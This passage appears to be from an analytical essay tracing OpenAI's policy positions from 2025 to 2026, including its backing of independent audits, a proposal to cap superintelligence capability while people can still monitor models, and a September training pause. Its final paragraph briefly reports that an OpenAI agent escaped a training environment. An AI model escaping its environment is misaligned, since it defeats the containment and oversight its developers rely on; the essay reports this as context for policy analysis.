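Five days later Lehane supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment of AI developers. Lehane had offered "purely voluntary" testing in March 2025.

OpenAI may have wanted such rules all along and waited for a better moment, or it may have changed its mind after seeing what its models could do. The July hack can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had proposed compulsory federal evaluations in June. Either way, the 2025 filing was a poor guide to what the company would support 18 months later.

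On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

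Under the strict rule, most of this proposal would count as safety content, and a word count would show a large recovery since 2025, but it would not show what the proposal leaves out. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal was also vague, but it would at least have let the government refuse a licence.

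Altman and Brockman argued that the rules had to be shared because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. The same concern may also explain why, as the Future of Life Institute observed, companies that had weakened their own pledges to pause were publicly calling for a pause. They may have sincerely wanted everyone to stop but been unwilling to stop alone.

In September, OpenAI briefly paused training and testing of its most capable models on its own, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is better evidence of its priorities than any word count, because a company that cares little about safety can write a long post but is less likely to delay its best models. However, the pause came after one of OpenAI's agents had escaped a training environment, and a company worried only about its own security and reputation might have done the same.
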